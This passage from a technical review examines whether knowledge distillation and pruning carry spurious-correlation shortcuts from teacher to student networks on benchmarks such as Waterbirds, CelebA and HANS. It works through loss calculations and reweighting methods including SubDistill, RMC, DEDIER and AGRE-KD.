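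The evidence of harm is stronger on the image datasets. The undistilled networks had higher worst-group accuracy than the distilled ones in 13 of the 15 combinations of teacher and student size. The difference averaged about two points across all 15, and the largest was 7.5. These figures combine ERM with several debiasing methods, so they don't show whether the students copied shortcuts from ERM teachers or whether imitating a teacher interfered with the students' own debiasing.

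These results are compatible with Lee and Lee's, whose experiments showed that a debiased teacher can greatly help a student that would otherwise train by ERM. If the student already uses a debiasing method, the teacher seems to improve out-of-distribution performance little and may slightly harm it. The teacher's outputs may partly replace debiased training without adding to it.

All the students described so far are classifiers. Developers often distill generative language models differently, by training the student on text the teacher wrote, including step-by-step reasoning. These results may not apply to such students, because their targets and transfer sets are different.

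### Distillation compared with pruning

Two studies compared distilled and pruned image networks of equal size under distribution shift and reached opposite conclusions. Hoffmann, Agnihotri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards improving robustness of compressed CNNs*, started from a ResNet-50 trained on heavily altered images to make it robust. They made two smaller networks from it, one by removing about half of its individual weights and the other by distilling it into a ResNet-18. They tested both on 100 ImageNet classes, using ordinary photographs, photographs with corruptions such as noise and fog, and renditions such as drawings.

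In *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024), Shen, Edalati and colleagues used Office-31, a set of 4,110 pictures of 31 kinds of office objects from three sources: Amazon's website, a webcam and a digital camera. They trained each network on one source and tested it on the other two. Their pruning method removed whole filters.

The table shows accuracy in percent for networks compressed from a ResNet-50 to about 11 million weights. The figures for Hoffmann and colleagues are converted from error rates.

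| Network | Hoffmann and colleagues: ordinary | Corrupted | Renditions | Shen and colleagues: same source | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 93.8 | 79.4 | 59.1 | 92.6 | 76.6 |
| Pruned | 92.7 | 79.2 | 55.0 | 89.3 | 61.8 |
| Distilled | 89.4 | 74.0 | 50.0 | 93.2 | 68.6 |
| ResNet-18 without a teacher | 87.0 | 72.0 | 46.4 | 91.0 | 68.8 |

In each study, the compressed network that did better under shift also did better on ordinary data. Hoffmann and colleagues' pruned network was ahead by about five points on both shifted sets and by 3.3 points on ordinary photographs. Shen and colleagues' distilled network was ahead by 6.8 points on the other sources and by 3.9 points on the same source.

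The type of pruning probably explains part of the disagreement. Hoffmann and colleagues found that removing filters reduced accuracy under shift more than removing individual weights did. In the Office-31 study, the student also began as a complete ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, while filter pruning removed parts of a pretrained network. The damage grew with the amount removed. When Shen and colleagues pruned a ResNet-152 by 81%, to the size of a ResNet-18, it scored 89.0% on the same source but only 41.8% on the others. A ResNet-18 distilled from the same network scored 92.4% and 69.1%.

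Neither study found distillation much worse than training a ResNet-18 without a teacher. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, distillation improved accuracy on all three test sets. On Office-31, the ResNet-50's student gained about two points on the same source and stayed level on the others, much like Cheng and colleagues' distilled students.

None of these shifts involves a cue tied to particular labels, so the tests don't measure reliance on a shortcut. They do show that a student can learn some kinds of robustness from a teacher's outputs on ordinary images. When Hoffmann and colleagues distilled robust teachers using only clean photographs, the students' error on corrupted photographs fell by up to 12%. The students of the most helpful teacher were no more accurate on clean photographs than the other distilled students, so higher accuracy on them can't explain the gain. A shortcut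 is a harder problem because following it gives the right answer on most of the transfer set.

Du and colleagues' BERT experiments allow a comparison of pruning and distillation on HANS, which tests for reliance on shortcuts. At 40% sparsity, their pruned BERT had 65.4 million weights, almost the same number as MiniLM. The pruned model scored 84.0% on MNLI and 54.7% on HANS, while MiniLM fine-tuned on labels alone scored 83.1% and 51.4%. But when MiniLM also learned from a fine-tuned BERT, its HANS accuracy rose to 53.7%, and its average relative bias was 1.103, practically the same as the pruned model's 1.101.

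Combining the two methods worked better than either alone. When Du and colleagues used the fine-tuned BERT's outputs to guide training during pruning, the pruned model scored 84.1% on MNLI and 56.2% on HANS, and its average relative bias fell to 1.063. It still scored below BERT-base's 59.8% on HANS, though its MNLI accuracy was almost the same.

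## Why matching the teacher's outputs does not fix which feature the student uses

A student can match its teacher's outputs on every image in the transfer set while using a different feature. If all the waterbirds in the set are on water and all the landbirds are on land, a student that uses only the background will match a teacher that uses only the bird. Their outputs will differ only on images outside the set, such as a waterbird on land.

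This could explain why the students that Lee and Lee distilled from debiased teachers lost part of their teachers' resistance to the shortcut. The explanation needs four premises:

1. Distillation compares the student with the teacher only on the transfer set.
2. On bias-aligned examples, the shortcut predicts the teacher's answer.
3. Bias-conflicting examples are few, so they add little to the average loss.
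4. Training finds the easier rule first, and the shortcut is the easier rule.

The first premise follows from how the loss is defined. The others can fail, depending on the data, the student and the training.

### How little the shortcut costs on Waterbirds

Suppose a share ε of the transfer set is bias-conflicting. The average distillation loss is then

L = (1 − ε) · D_aligned + ε · D_conflicting

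Each D is the average divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities on that kind of example. If ε is zero, the second term disappears, and a student that uses only the background can have the same loss as one that uses only the bird.

On Waterbirds, ε is 5%, because 240 of the 4,795 training images are bias-conflicting (184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land).

Lee and Lee print these counts with the two bird types swapped, giving 56 landbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, describe the smallest group as waterbirds on land, and the counts in *ExMap* match that description. The group accuracies of Lee and Lee's ERM student also confirm the swap, since they give the published average of 75.0% with the bird types corrected but 67.2% with the names as printed.

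An example with invented numbers shows how little using the shortcut worsens a student's match to the teacher. Suppose the teacher assigns 95% probability to the correct answer on every image. The table compares three possible students at temperature 1.

| Student | Loss, bias-aligned | Loss, bias-conflicting | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the background, 95% confident | 0 | 2.65 | 0.133 |
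| Uses only the bird, 75% confident | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Uses only the bird, 95% confident | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The background-only student gets all 240 bias-conflicting images wrong, but its average loss is lower than that of a student that gets every image right with 75% confidence. A student that copies the teacher exactly still has the lowest loss. The Waterbirds transfer set therefore favors the bird over the background, but only weakly, and which feature the student uses depends heavily on whether training reaches the lowest-loss solution.

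Some evidence suggests that networks learn the background first. After one epoch of ERM, a ResNet-50 trained by Sagawa and colleagues classified 86.2% of the Waterbirds training images correctly, but only 7.1% of the worst group. Part of this gap may be unrelated to backgrounds, because 77% of the training images show landbirds and a network that often answers "landbird" will misclassify many waterbirds. The network was also trained on labels, not a teacher's outputs. According to *Distilled Circuits* (2025), Wu, Lubana and colleagues showed in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (2024) that standard distillation often favors simple rules and so leads students to rely on spurious correlations.

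### Digits on bird photographs

In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026), Chormai, Müller and Montavon tested the extreme case, a transfer set with no bias-conflicting examples. They distilled teachers trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs into students that only had to distinguish five birds: spoonbill, flamingo, crane, limpkin and bustard. They pasted a handwritten digit into a top corner of some images, covering a sixteenth of the area. In the training images, each kind of bird had its own digit, so every marked flamingo image had a 1. In the test images, they chose the digits at random.

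They compared five methods. One matches only the teacher's output probabilities. The other four also match internal layers:

- Attention transfer matches maps of where in the image a layer is most active.
- Variational information distillation (VID) trains the student's layers to share as much information as possible with the teacher's.
- VKD compares the two networks' features through a projection that preserves lengths and angles.
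- SubDistill matches only the part of the teacher's features that matters for the five birds.

The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The share of marked images is the same in training and testing.

| Teacher and student | Marked | Teacher | Outputs only | Attention transfer | VID | VKD | SubDistill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to a smaller ResNet-18 | 0% | 98.0 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 93.6 |
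| | 50% | 97.6 | 83.9 | 86.9 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 91.7 |
| | 100% | 97.2 | 45.6 | 52.0 | 61.6 | 57.2 | 86.4 |
| WideResNet-101 to MobileNetV4 | 0% | 98.4 | 90.0 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 91.1 | 96.8 |
| | 50% | 98.0 | 62.7 | 63.3 | 67.1 | 75.1 | 92.7 |
| | 100% | 98.4 | 32.0 | 29.3 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 66.9 |
| Vision transformer to EfficientFormer | 0% | 99.6 | 91.9 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| | 50% | 99.6 | 72.7 | 73.3 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 92.1 |
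| | 100% | 99.6 | 24.0 | 24.3 | 28.1 | 28.5 | 58.3 |

With a random digit on every image, the teachers scored between 97.2% and 99.6%, so they practically ignored the digits. The students that matched only the teachers' outputs scored 45.6%, 32.0% and 24.0%, compared with 20% for guessing. About a fifth of the digits matched the bird by chance. If these students got all of those images right, they were correct on only about 32%, 15% and 5% of the images with a misleading digit.

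Leaving half the training images unmarked helped less than one might expect. The student had to learn something about birds to classify those images, but the transfer set had no images with a misleading digit, so the student was not penalized for following a digit when there was one. With half the images unmarked, the MobileNetV4 student trained on outputs alone scored 62.7%. If it kept its clean accuracy of 90.0% on unmarked test images and got every image with a matching digit right, it was correct on only about a fifth of those with a misleading digit.

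Chormai and colleagues also tested directly what the students were using. They divided each image into a grid of 16 patches, changed one patch at a time, and measured the effect on the network's output f:

relevance of patch p = f(image) − f(image with patch p replaced)

The researchers replaced the digit with a different digit, which is a cleaner test than covering it. They replaced any other patch with a uniform average color. After training on fully marked images, the outputs-only and VID students depended mainly on the digit, while the SubDistill student depended mainly on the bird. Of the three students, only SubDistill's had patch relevances that correlated positively with the teacher's.

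These results are strong evidence that matching outputs doesn't determine which feature a student uses, but weaker evidence about how large the problem is in practice. The cue is artificial, always in the same corner, and perfectly correlated with the bird in marked training images. The researchers also chose training settings and stopping times using validation images with random digits. An engineer who doesn't know about the shortcut wouldn't have such images and would probably get worse results.

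Even on clean images, which had no digits, students trained only on their teachers' outputs scored 7 to 8 points below those teachers, so a small part of the gap on marked images is a general loss of accuracy. The study includes no student trained on labels without a teacher, so it can't show whether distillation caused the students to rely on the shortcut or only failed to prevent it.

### What SubDistill adds

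Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, developed SubDistill for students that need only a few of their teacher's classes. At each chosen layer, the method looks for the part of the teacher's activations that most affects its decision. It measures the decision by the margin between the teacher's two most probable classes:

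Δ = log [ p(top class) / p(second class) ]

From the activations and their influence on Δ, the method calculates K directions, collected in a matrix U, that account for as much of the margin as possible. Further terms keep the calculation stable. The student then learns to reproduce the teacher's activations along those directions, by minimizing

average of ‖ V(a_S − μ_S) − Uᵀ(a_T − μ_T) ‖²

Here a_S and a_T are the student's and teacher's activations, and μ_S and μ_T are their averages. Subtracting the averages makes the loss easier to minimize. V is a learned matrix that can only rotate or reflect the student's activations.

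The restriction on V matters because many older methods allow any linear map between the two networks. Such a map could filter out the digit before the comparison, even if most of the student's activations reflected it. A rotation can't discard anything, so activations that reflect the digit count as an error unless the teacher has them too.

To match the teacher's activations, the student also has to use the rest of the image, not just the digit. All the marked flamingos have the same digit, but the teacher's activations differ from one flamingo photograph to the next. The teacher's output probabilities vary between photographs too, but there are far fewer probabilities than activations per image.

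Even so, matching internal layers was not always enough. With every image marked, the MobileNetV4 students trained with the other three layer-matching methods scored between 28.4% and 30.7%, no better than the one trained on outputs alone. VKD restricts its projection in a similar way to SubDistill, so that restriction can't be the whole explanation. SubDistill's choice of relevant directions may have made the difference, but the experiments with digits didn't test its parts separately. The shortcut also still hurt SubDistill students, which scored 30 points lower than on clean data in the MobileNetV4 pair and 38 points lower in the transformer pair.

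### Changing the transfer set

If the transfer set is the problem, a different one should change what the student learns. Lee and Lee tested this with feature matching. They gave the student a frozen copy of the teacher's last layer and trained the remaining layers to reproduce the features that the teacher feeds into it. This needs no labels, so any images can be used. They ran it on the biased training data, using the existing method SimKD, and then on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy in percent for each group, with the bird types corrected.

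| Group | Teacher | Student, biased data | Student, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 93.4 | 89.4 | 85.0 |
| Landbirds on water | 90.8 | 71.4 | 82.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 91.7 | 92.1 | 91.1 |
| Waterbirds on land | 91.0 | 84.6 | 90.4 |
| Women who are not blond | 93.8 | 93.2 | 92.6 |
| Men who are not blond | 93.8 | 93.0 | 93.2 |
| Blond women | 92.1 | 92.2 | 90.1 |
| Blond men | 90.7 | 89.0 | 80.6 |

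On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 71.4% to 82.1%. The student trained on the biased data was 18.0 points more accurate on landbirds on land than on landbirds on water. With ImageNet, the difference was 2.9 points, close to the teacher's 2.6. For waterbirds, the difference fell from 7.5 points to 0.7, the same as the teacher's. Judging by these differences, the student trained with ImageNet depended on the background about as little as its teacher did. However, it was worse at recognizing landbirds in general, and its average accuracy, weighted to the training proportions, fell from 89.2% to 86.3%.

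The same change made results worse on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy fell from 89.0% to 80.6%, and the difference between blond women and blond men grew from 3.2 to 9.5 points. Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.0% to 92.4%. ImageNet contains many kinds of birds but has no classes for hair color, so it may have few images on which the teacher's hair-color features vary usefully. A transfer set without the training correlation helps little if the teacher's core features don't vary usefully across its images.

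The amount of data could also explain the pattern. ImageNet has more than a million training images and Waterbirds fewer than 5,000, so the Waterbirds student might have improved with any large collection of photographs. The CelebA student already had a large training set. A fairer test would compare transfer sets of equal size that differ only in how strongly background and bird type are correlated. Cheng and colleagues also suggest better augmentation data as a remedy.

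### Fitting the rare examples without learning the rule

It is only partly true that bias-conflicting examples have little weight. At temperature 1, the gradient of an example's distillation loss with respect to the student's logits is the difference between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. In the invented example above, once the student has learned the background rule, this difference is zero on every bias-aligned image and 0.90 on every bias-conflicting one. The remaining gradient then comes entirely from the 240 bias-conflicting images, and with enough training and a large enough network, the student should eventually fit them.

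Networks do fit training images that contradict a shortcut, but they often keep relying on the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM until it classified every training image correctly, and it still scored only 60.0% on the worst test group. A network can do this by following the background in most cases and memorizing the exceptions. A student could match its teacher on all 4,795 images in the same way, so even a perfect match on the transfer set does not determine which feature the student uses.

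Lee and Lee saw signs of this in distillation. They trained a student on the features of a JTT teacher, without labels, and it reached 100% training accuracy in every Waterbirds group. But its worst-group accuracy on test images was 77.0%, compared with 86.0% for the teacher.

A network that can't fit every training example fits the premise better, because it gets the few exceptions wrong while its average accuracy stays high. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a network with ERM and a strong penalty on large weights, it classified 97.6% of the training images correctly but only 35.7% of those in the worst group. On test images from that group, its accuracy was 21.3%.

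However, a few bias-conflicting examples can be enough to pass on most of the teacher's resistance to bias. Lee and Lee's students, distilled at α = 1 from group DRO teachers, kept worst-group accuracies above 84% on both Waterbirds and CelebA despite the biased data. On Waterbirds, the student did better than either feature-matching student, which would be hard to explain if the 240 bias-conflicting examples only allowed memorization.

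Two differences may account for the contrast with the digit experiments. Waterbirds has some images that contradict the shortcut, whereas the marked bird photographs had none. The students' starting weights also differed, which matters because whether the shortcut is the easier rule depends on what the student can already recognize. Lee and Lee's students started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which probably made the birds easier to use from the beginning, while Chormai and colleagues report starting theirs from random weights.

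The number of training examples in a group alone doesn't determine the student's accuracy on that group either. The student that matched the teacher's features on the biased data had a test accuracy of 71.4% on landbirds on water, which had 184 training images, and 84.6% on the group with only 56.

### Does the student match the teacher at all?

The argument so far is based on the assumption that a student matches its teacher on the transfer set and goes wrong elsewhere. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, found that students often fail to match their teachers even on the images used for distillation. They measured fidelity as the share of images for which teacher and student predict the same class, and examined two possible causes of low fidelity. The transfer set might not contain enough information to identify the teacher's solution,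 or training might fail to find it.

They first varied the transfer set. The teacher was an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks classifying CIFAR-100 images, and the student was a single ResNet-56 trained only on the teacher's outputs. The student agreed with the teacher on 86% of test images with the best of many ways of altering and adding images, and on 84.5% with ordinary flips and crops at the same temperature. Students of a different teacher often agreed with the first teacher almost as much, which means that much of the agreement came from both networks being accurate, not from anything specific to that teacher.

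Stanton and colleagues then distilled a ResNet-20 into an identical ResNet-20, so the student had enough capacity to match its teacher exactly. It still agreed with the teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 epochs and 83.3% after 5,000. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the teacher's final weights made up at least 37.5% of the mixture used as the student's starting weights. With 25% or less, training settled on a worse solution. They conclude that optimization is the main obstacle and that the choice of transfer set matters less.

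This weakens the transfer set as a general explanation for why students differ from teachers, but it is only weak evidence about shortcuts, because Stanton and colleagues' experiments had no known spurious attribute. More varied images could matter much more when the original images don't distinguish between two rules. The two causes can also work together. If training can't match the teacher everywhere, the remaining disagreements may fall mostly on rare examples, though Stanton and colleagues didn't measure agreement by group.

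Average fidelity is a poor guide to shortcut reliance. Lee and Lee's debiased Waterbirds teacher classifies about 93% of bias-aligned test images correctly, so the background predicts its answer on about 93% of them. If the test images were weighted to match the training proportions, a student that used only the background would agree with this teacher on about 89% of them. That is higher than the 86% agreement in the CIFAR-100 experiment with the five-network teacher. On the balanced test set, the same student would agree with the Waterbirds teacher on only about 51% of images.

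Later studies disagree about how closely fidelity and accuracy go together. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong correlation between test fidelity and the gains from distillation when teacher and student have the same architecture, although fidelity never reached 100%. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a weak correlation that wasn't statistically significant, but it measured how similar the written responses were, not whether teacher and student chose the same class. Neither result shows whether students agree with their teachers on examples where a shortcut gives the wrong answer.

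Wu and colleagues define a good student as one that responds as the teacher does when one property of the input changes and the others stay the same. For example, if changing the background behind a bird from water to land doesn't change the teacher's output, it shouldn't change the student's. According to an abstract of the same work, *What Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Jacobian matching and contrastive learning help produce such students, though not perfectly.

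Jacobian matching trains the student to copy how the teacher's outputs change with small changes to the input, as well as the outputs themselves. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) shows that this is equivalent to distillation on inputs with added noise. To see why, let g be the difference between a teacher output and the matching student output, and add random noise with variance s² to each pixel. Ignoring curvature, the average squared difference is

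average of g(x + noise)² ≈ g(x)² + s² · ‖∇g(x)‖²

The first term is ordinary output matching. The second is small only if the student is as sensitive to each pixel as the teacher is. The teacher ignores the background, so a student that relies on it would have a higher loss than one that doesn't, even if every bird in the transfer set were on its usual background. But the second term compares only how the two models respond to small changes in each image, and replacing a lake with a forest is a large change.

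## How labels, soft targets and example weights change what the student learns

The usual distillation loss also includes the correct labels, which may bring the shortcut back even when the teacher is debiased. A teacher that relies on the bird is more confident when the bird is easy to recognize, and a student can't reproduce those differences in confidence from the background alone. The label is the same for every waterbird, so fitting it doesn't require the student to learn those differences.

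### What a soft target adds

Suppose two training images show waterbirds on the same stretch of water. The teacher assigns "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 for the image where the bird is in plain view and 0.70 for the one where it is half hidden. A student that uses only the background has to give both images the same probability.

If this student learns from the labels alone, it can raise that probability towards 1 and fit both images perfectly. If it learns from the teacher's outputs alone, its best single answer is their average, 0.825, and some divergence remains:

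KL(0.95 ‖ 0.825) = 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.825) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.175) = 0.071

KL(0.70 ‖ 0.825) = 0.70 · ln(0.70/0.825) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.175) = 0.047

average = 0.059 nats (the unit for natural logarithms)

A student that uses the bird can reduce this to zero. The soft targets therefore favor the core feature even though the shortcut gives the right answer on both images.

Adding the labels weakens this effect. The combined loss is lowest when the student's probability is a weighted average of the teacher's probability and the label, which counts as 1. The table shows how much more loss the background-only student has at temperature 1 than a student that can answer each image separately.

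| α | Best answers for the two images | Best single answer | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (teacher only) | 0.95 and 0.70 | 0.825 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0.975 and 0.85 | 0.9125 | 0.027 |
| 0 (labels only) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

This could explain why the student networks in Lee and Lee's experiments kept much more of their teachers' worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA at α = 1 than at α = 0.5, but the experiments don't isolate the cause. Labels also contradict the shortcut on bias-conflicting images, even more strongly than the teacher's outputs do.

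Soft targets help only if the teacher's confidence varies with the core feature. If the teacher relies on the background, its confidence may depend on how much water is visible, and training the student to match that confidence would teach it the shortcut in finer detail. If the teacher fits its training images almost perfectly, it gives the correct label a probability near 1 for both birds, so its outputs contain little more information than the labels.

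Two experiments at α = 1 would test the hypothesis. The first would replace each of the teacher's outputs with its top answer at full confidence. If the hypothesis is right, worst-group accuracy should fall towards the level that labels alone produce. The second would shuffle the teacher's outputs among images with the same label and background, which keeps the targets equally soft but breaks their connection with the bird in each image. If worst-group accuracy stayed high, the softness of the targets would be enough to explain the benefit.

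### Students trained without labels

Labels can't be the only cause, because students trained without them also lose worst-group accuracy. In *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation*, Kenfack, Aïvodji and Ebrahimi Kahou (2024) trained each student only on the averaged outputs of ten teachers. The teachers were ResNet-50s or BERT models, and the students were ResNet-18s or DistilBERTs. To debias a network, the researchers retrained its last layer on held-out data balanced across groups. The table shows average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent, over three runs.

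| Network | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers, ERM | 85.7 / 65.6 | 95.4 / 37.5 | 90.0 / 75.9 |
| Small network, ERM | 83.8 / 54.1 | 95.5 / 32.3 | 90.1 / 75.5 |
| Student of ERM teachers | 79.2 / 46.4 | 95.5 / 28.8 | 90.9 / 74.7 |
| Teachers, debiased | 94.2 / 90.9 | 93.7 / 90.1 | 85.9 / 77.9 |
| Small network, debiased | 91.4 / 86.7 | 92.3 / 88.9 | 85.7 / 76.5 |
| Student of debiased teachers | 90.8 / 82.9 | 92.4 / 83.4 | 90.8 / 75.0 |

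On Waterbirds and CelebA, the students of debiased teachers lost 8.0 and 6.7 points of worst-group accuracy and 3.4 and 1.3 points of average accuracy. On CivilComments, the student's average accuracy was 4.9 points above its teachers', but its worst-group accuracy was 2.9 points below. Its teachers had given up some accuracy on common groups to do better on rare ones, and the student partly reversed that trade, although no label rewarded this.

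The CelebA results with ERM teachers come close to testing the claim directly, because the teachers, the student and a small network trained without a teacher had average accuracies within 0.1 points of each other. The student's worst-group accuracy was 8.7 points below its teachers' and 3.5 points below the small network's, so small size alone doesn't seem to explain the whole loss. The evidence that distillation added to the loss is suggestive at best, though, because 3.5 points is only about six of the 180 blond men in the test set, and the small network's results had a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

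### Students that exaggerate the teacher's confidence

Stanton and colleagues found that students often fail to match their teachers even on the training images. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, compared the probabilities that teacher and student assigned to the teacher's predicted class on each example, in more than 20 settings. In image tasks, the student was often even less confident than the teacher on examples where the teacher's confidence was low. In most language tasks, the student was often even more confident on examples where the teacher's confidence was high. This pattern appeared even when teacher and student had the same architecture, so a lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation. It was absent in some language tasks where the architectures differed.

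Nagarajan and colleagues trace the exaggeration to the way gradient descent learns. In linear regression, it learns fastest along the directions in which the training inputs vary most. If λ measures the variation along a direction, T is the teacher's training time and t is the student's, then

share learned by the teacher = 1 − e^(−λT)

share learned by the student = (1 − e^(−λT)) · (1 − e^(−λt))

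The student learns only part of what the teacher has learned, and the teacher's own learning is incomplete, so the fractions they learn multiply. If λ is 1 for a strong direction and 0.1 for a weak one, and both networks train for a time of 3, the teacher learns 95% of the strong direction and 26% of the weak one, while the student learns 90% and 7%. The student therefore relies more on the strong direction, relative to the weak one, than the teacher does.

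This process would make the student rely more on the background than its teacher does if the background varies more than the bird, and less if the bird varies more. The main experiments include no test with a known shortcut. The proof covers only linear regression, and the difference disappears with enough training because all the shares approach 1. However, small neural networks trained on handwritten digits showed a similar preference for strong directions.

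The exaggeration can help when some labels are wrong. In an experiment with deliberately mislabelled CIFAR-100 images, the teacher had low confidence in the wrong labels and the student had even less. The student was also about 3% more accurate than its identically built teacher. But to a network that relies on the background, a waterbird on land looks much like a mislabelled landbird. The same exaggeration might therefore lower the student's confidence in the correct labels of bias-conflicting examples, though this is untested.

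In the same study, switching from the teacher's outputs to labels partway through training improved accuracy when the teacher hadn't fitted its own training data well, and reduced it when the teacher had fitted that data perfectly. Group DRO teachers often don't fit their training data perfectly, so an engineer who judges students of these teachers only by average accuracy may add labels, even if this lowers worst-group accuracy.

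A student can also magnify its teacher's errors, according to Kenfack and colleagues' summary of *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021). This could happen if the student exaggerates the teacher's doubt. For example, if the teacher assigns a probability of 0.55 to the correct one of two classes and the student lowers it to 0.45, the student misclassifies an example that the teacher got right.

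*Teacher's pet* proposes reducing the teacher's influence on classes where the teacher is less reliable. But it studies the worst class, not groups defined by a spurious attribute. Adjusting for a whole class treats waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water alike, although a biased teacher may be reliable only on those on water.

### Softening the easy examples

Du and colleagues report that compressed BERT models are overconfident on easy examples, although their main text gives no figures for this. Their remedy, Robust Model Compression (RMC), softens the teacher's outputs most on the examples it judges easy. To estimate difficulty, they prune BERT-base to five sparsities from 20% to 85% and calculate each training example's loss at each one. If the variance v of the five losses is small, they treat the example as easy. They convert v into a difficulty d between a chosen floor f and 1,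 then use d to soften the teacher's probabilities p into the targets s:

dᵢ = f + (1 − f) · (vᵢ − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)

sᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ^dᵢ / Σₖ pᵢₖ^dᵢ

Raising the probabilities to the power d is equivalent to setting the temperature to 1/d, so RMC gives each example its own temperature. For MNLI, d is at least 0.5, so temperatures range from 1 for the hardest example to 2 for the easiest. If the teacher assigns 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 to the three answers on the easiest example, RMC changes these to about 0.76, 0.13 and 0.11. The student then gains less by becoming very confident on an example that a shortcut may solve. The training loss weights the softened outputs at 0.9 and the labels at 0.1.

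This variance matched the existing division of MNLI examples into easy and hard in 82.8% of cases. Calling every example easy would have matched in only about 56%, judging by the published accuracies. However, an example that all five models get badly wrong can also have a small variance, and RMC would then treat it as easy.

The table shows accuracy in percent and relative bias averaged over the three tasks, for BERT pruned to 40% sparsity and for MiniLM.

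| Model | Teacher's outputs | MNLI | HANS | Average relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned BERT | Unchanged | 84.1 | 56.2 | 1.063 |
| Pruned BERT | Softened equally | 84.2 | 56.5 | 1.036 |
| Pruned BERT | RMC | 84.2 | 58.6 | 0.990 |
| MiniLM | Unchanged | 83.1 | 53.7 | 1.103 |
| MiniLM | Softened equally | 82.7 | 53.8 | 1.085 |
| MiniLM | RMC | 83.7 | 57.8 | 1.041 |

Compared with unchanged outputs, RMC raised HANS accuracy by 2.4 points for pruned BERT and 4.1 for MiniLM without lowering MNLI accuracy. These gains are about 2 and 3.5 times, respectively, the rough standard error estimated earlier for such differences. Both models still scored below BERT-base's 59.8% on HANS. The pruned model's relative bias was 0.897 on fact-checking but 1.049 and 1.023 on the other two tasks, so its average is below 1 only because of fact-checking.

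It is less clear that adapting the softening to each example's difficulty caused the gain. The comparison that softened all examples equally used d = 0.9, a temperature of only 1.11. On MNLI, RMC's average d would be that high only if most examples had a variance close to the maximum. A fairer comparison would soften every example by RMC's average amount.

RMC more likely works by reducing the influence of easy examples on training than by giving the student more information about the core feature. At d = 0.5, the teacher's outputs of 0.95 and 0.70 in the waterbird example become 0.81 and 0.60, and the background-only student's extra loss falls from 0.059 to about 0.027.

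### Giving some examples more weight

Weighting the examples changes that influence more directly. DeTT, Lee and Lee's method, gives extra weight to examples that an earlier network got wrong. DEDIER, from *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, 2023), instead updates the example weights during training, using predictions from an early layer of the student. It relies on the idea that networks often learn spurious features in their early layers.

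DEDIER attaches a small classifier to an early layer and trains it to predict the label. In a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds for one epoch, such early classifiers got nearly all bias-conflicting images wrong. But only about 10–20% of their errors were on those images, so DEDIER also takes confidence into account. The margin m is the difference between the early classifier's two highest probabilities, and β and γ are settings:

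weight = 1 if the early prediction is right

weight = exp(β · m^γ) if it is wrong

If β = 4 and γ = 1, for example, an error with a margin of 0.1 has a weight of about 1.5, and one with a margin of 0.9 has about 37. The weight multiplies the example's distillation loss. Tiwari and colleagues set α to 1, so the student never trains on the labels directly. The labels still determine which early predictions are wrong, so they help identify images on which the shortcut fails.

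The students performed almost as well as their group DRO teachers. Their worst-group accuracy was 89.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for the teacher, and 89.6% on CelebA, compared with 90.0%. Average accuracy on these two datasets differed by no more than half a point. On CivilComments and MultiNLI, the students had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than their teachers, but their average accuracy was 1.7 and 1.3 points lower.

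The Waterbirds group results suggest that the student used the background about as little as its teacher did. The published table swaps the two bird types, as Lee and Lee's table does. With the names corrected, the student scored 94.1% on landbirds on land, 92.1% on landbirds on water, 90.6% on waterbirds on land and 89.8% on waterbirds on water. Its worst group was therefore waterbirds on water, where using the background as a shortcut gives the right answer.

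It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the weights. The results listed for ordinary distillation are identical to Lee and Lee's, so those students probably had different teachers and training from DEDIER's. On MultiNLI, average accuracy rose from 57.3% with ordinary distillation to 80.1% with DEDIER, a gain that is hard to attribute to weighting alone. DEDIER also needs group labels on validation data to choose its settings.

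Kenfack and colleagues weight teachers instead. Their method, AGRE-KD, uses an ERM network as an example of what to avoid. For each training example, it compares the student's gradient when learning from a teacher with its gradient when learning from the biased network. The teacher's weight is

weight = 1 − cos(gradient from the teacher, gradient from the biased network)

The weight is near 2 if the two gradients point in opposite directions and near 0 if they point the same way. (The sentence before the formula in the paper has this backwards.) All three tasks in the paper have two classes, so a teacher can only raise or lower the student's score for one class relative to the other. The cosine is therefore 1 or −1, and each teacher's weight is 0 or 2.

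Suppose the student assigns 0.6 to "waterbird" for a waterbird on land, and the biased network assigns 0.2. A teacher that assigns 0.4 would lower the student's probability, as the biased network would, so its weight is 0. A teacher that assigns 0.9 would raise it, so its weight is 2.

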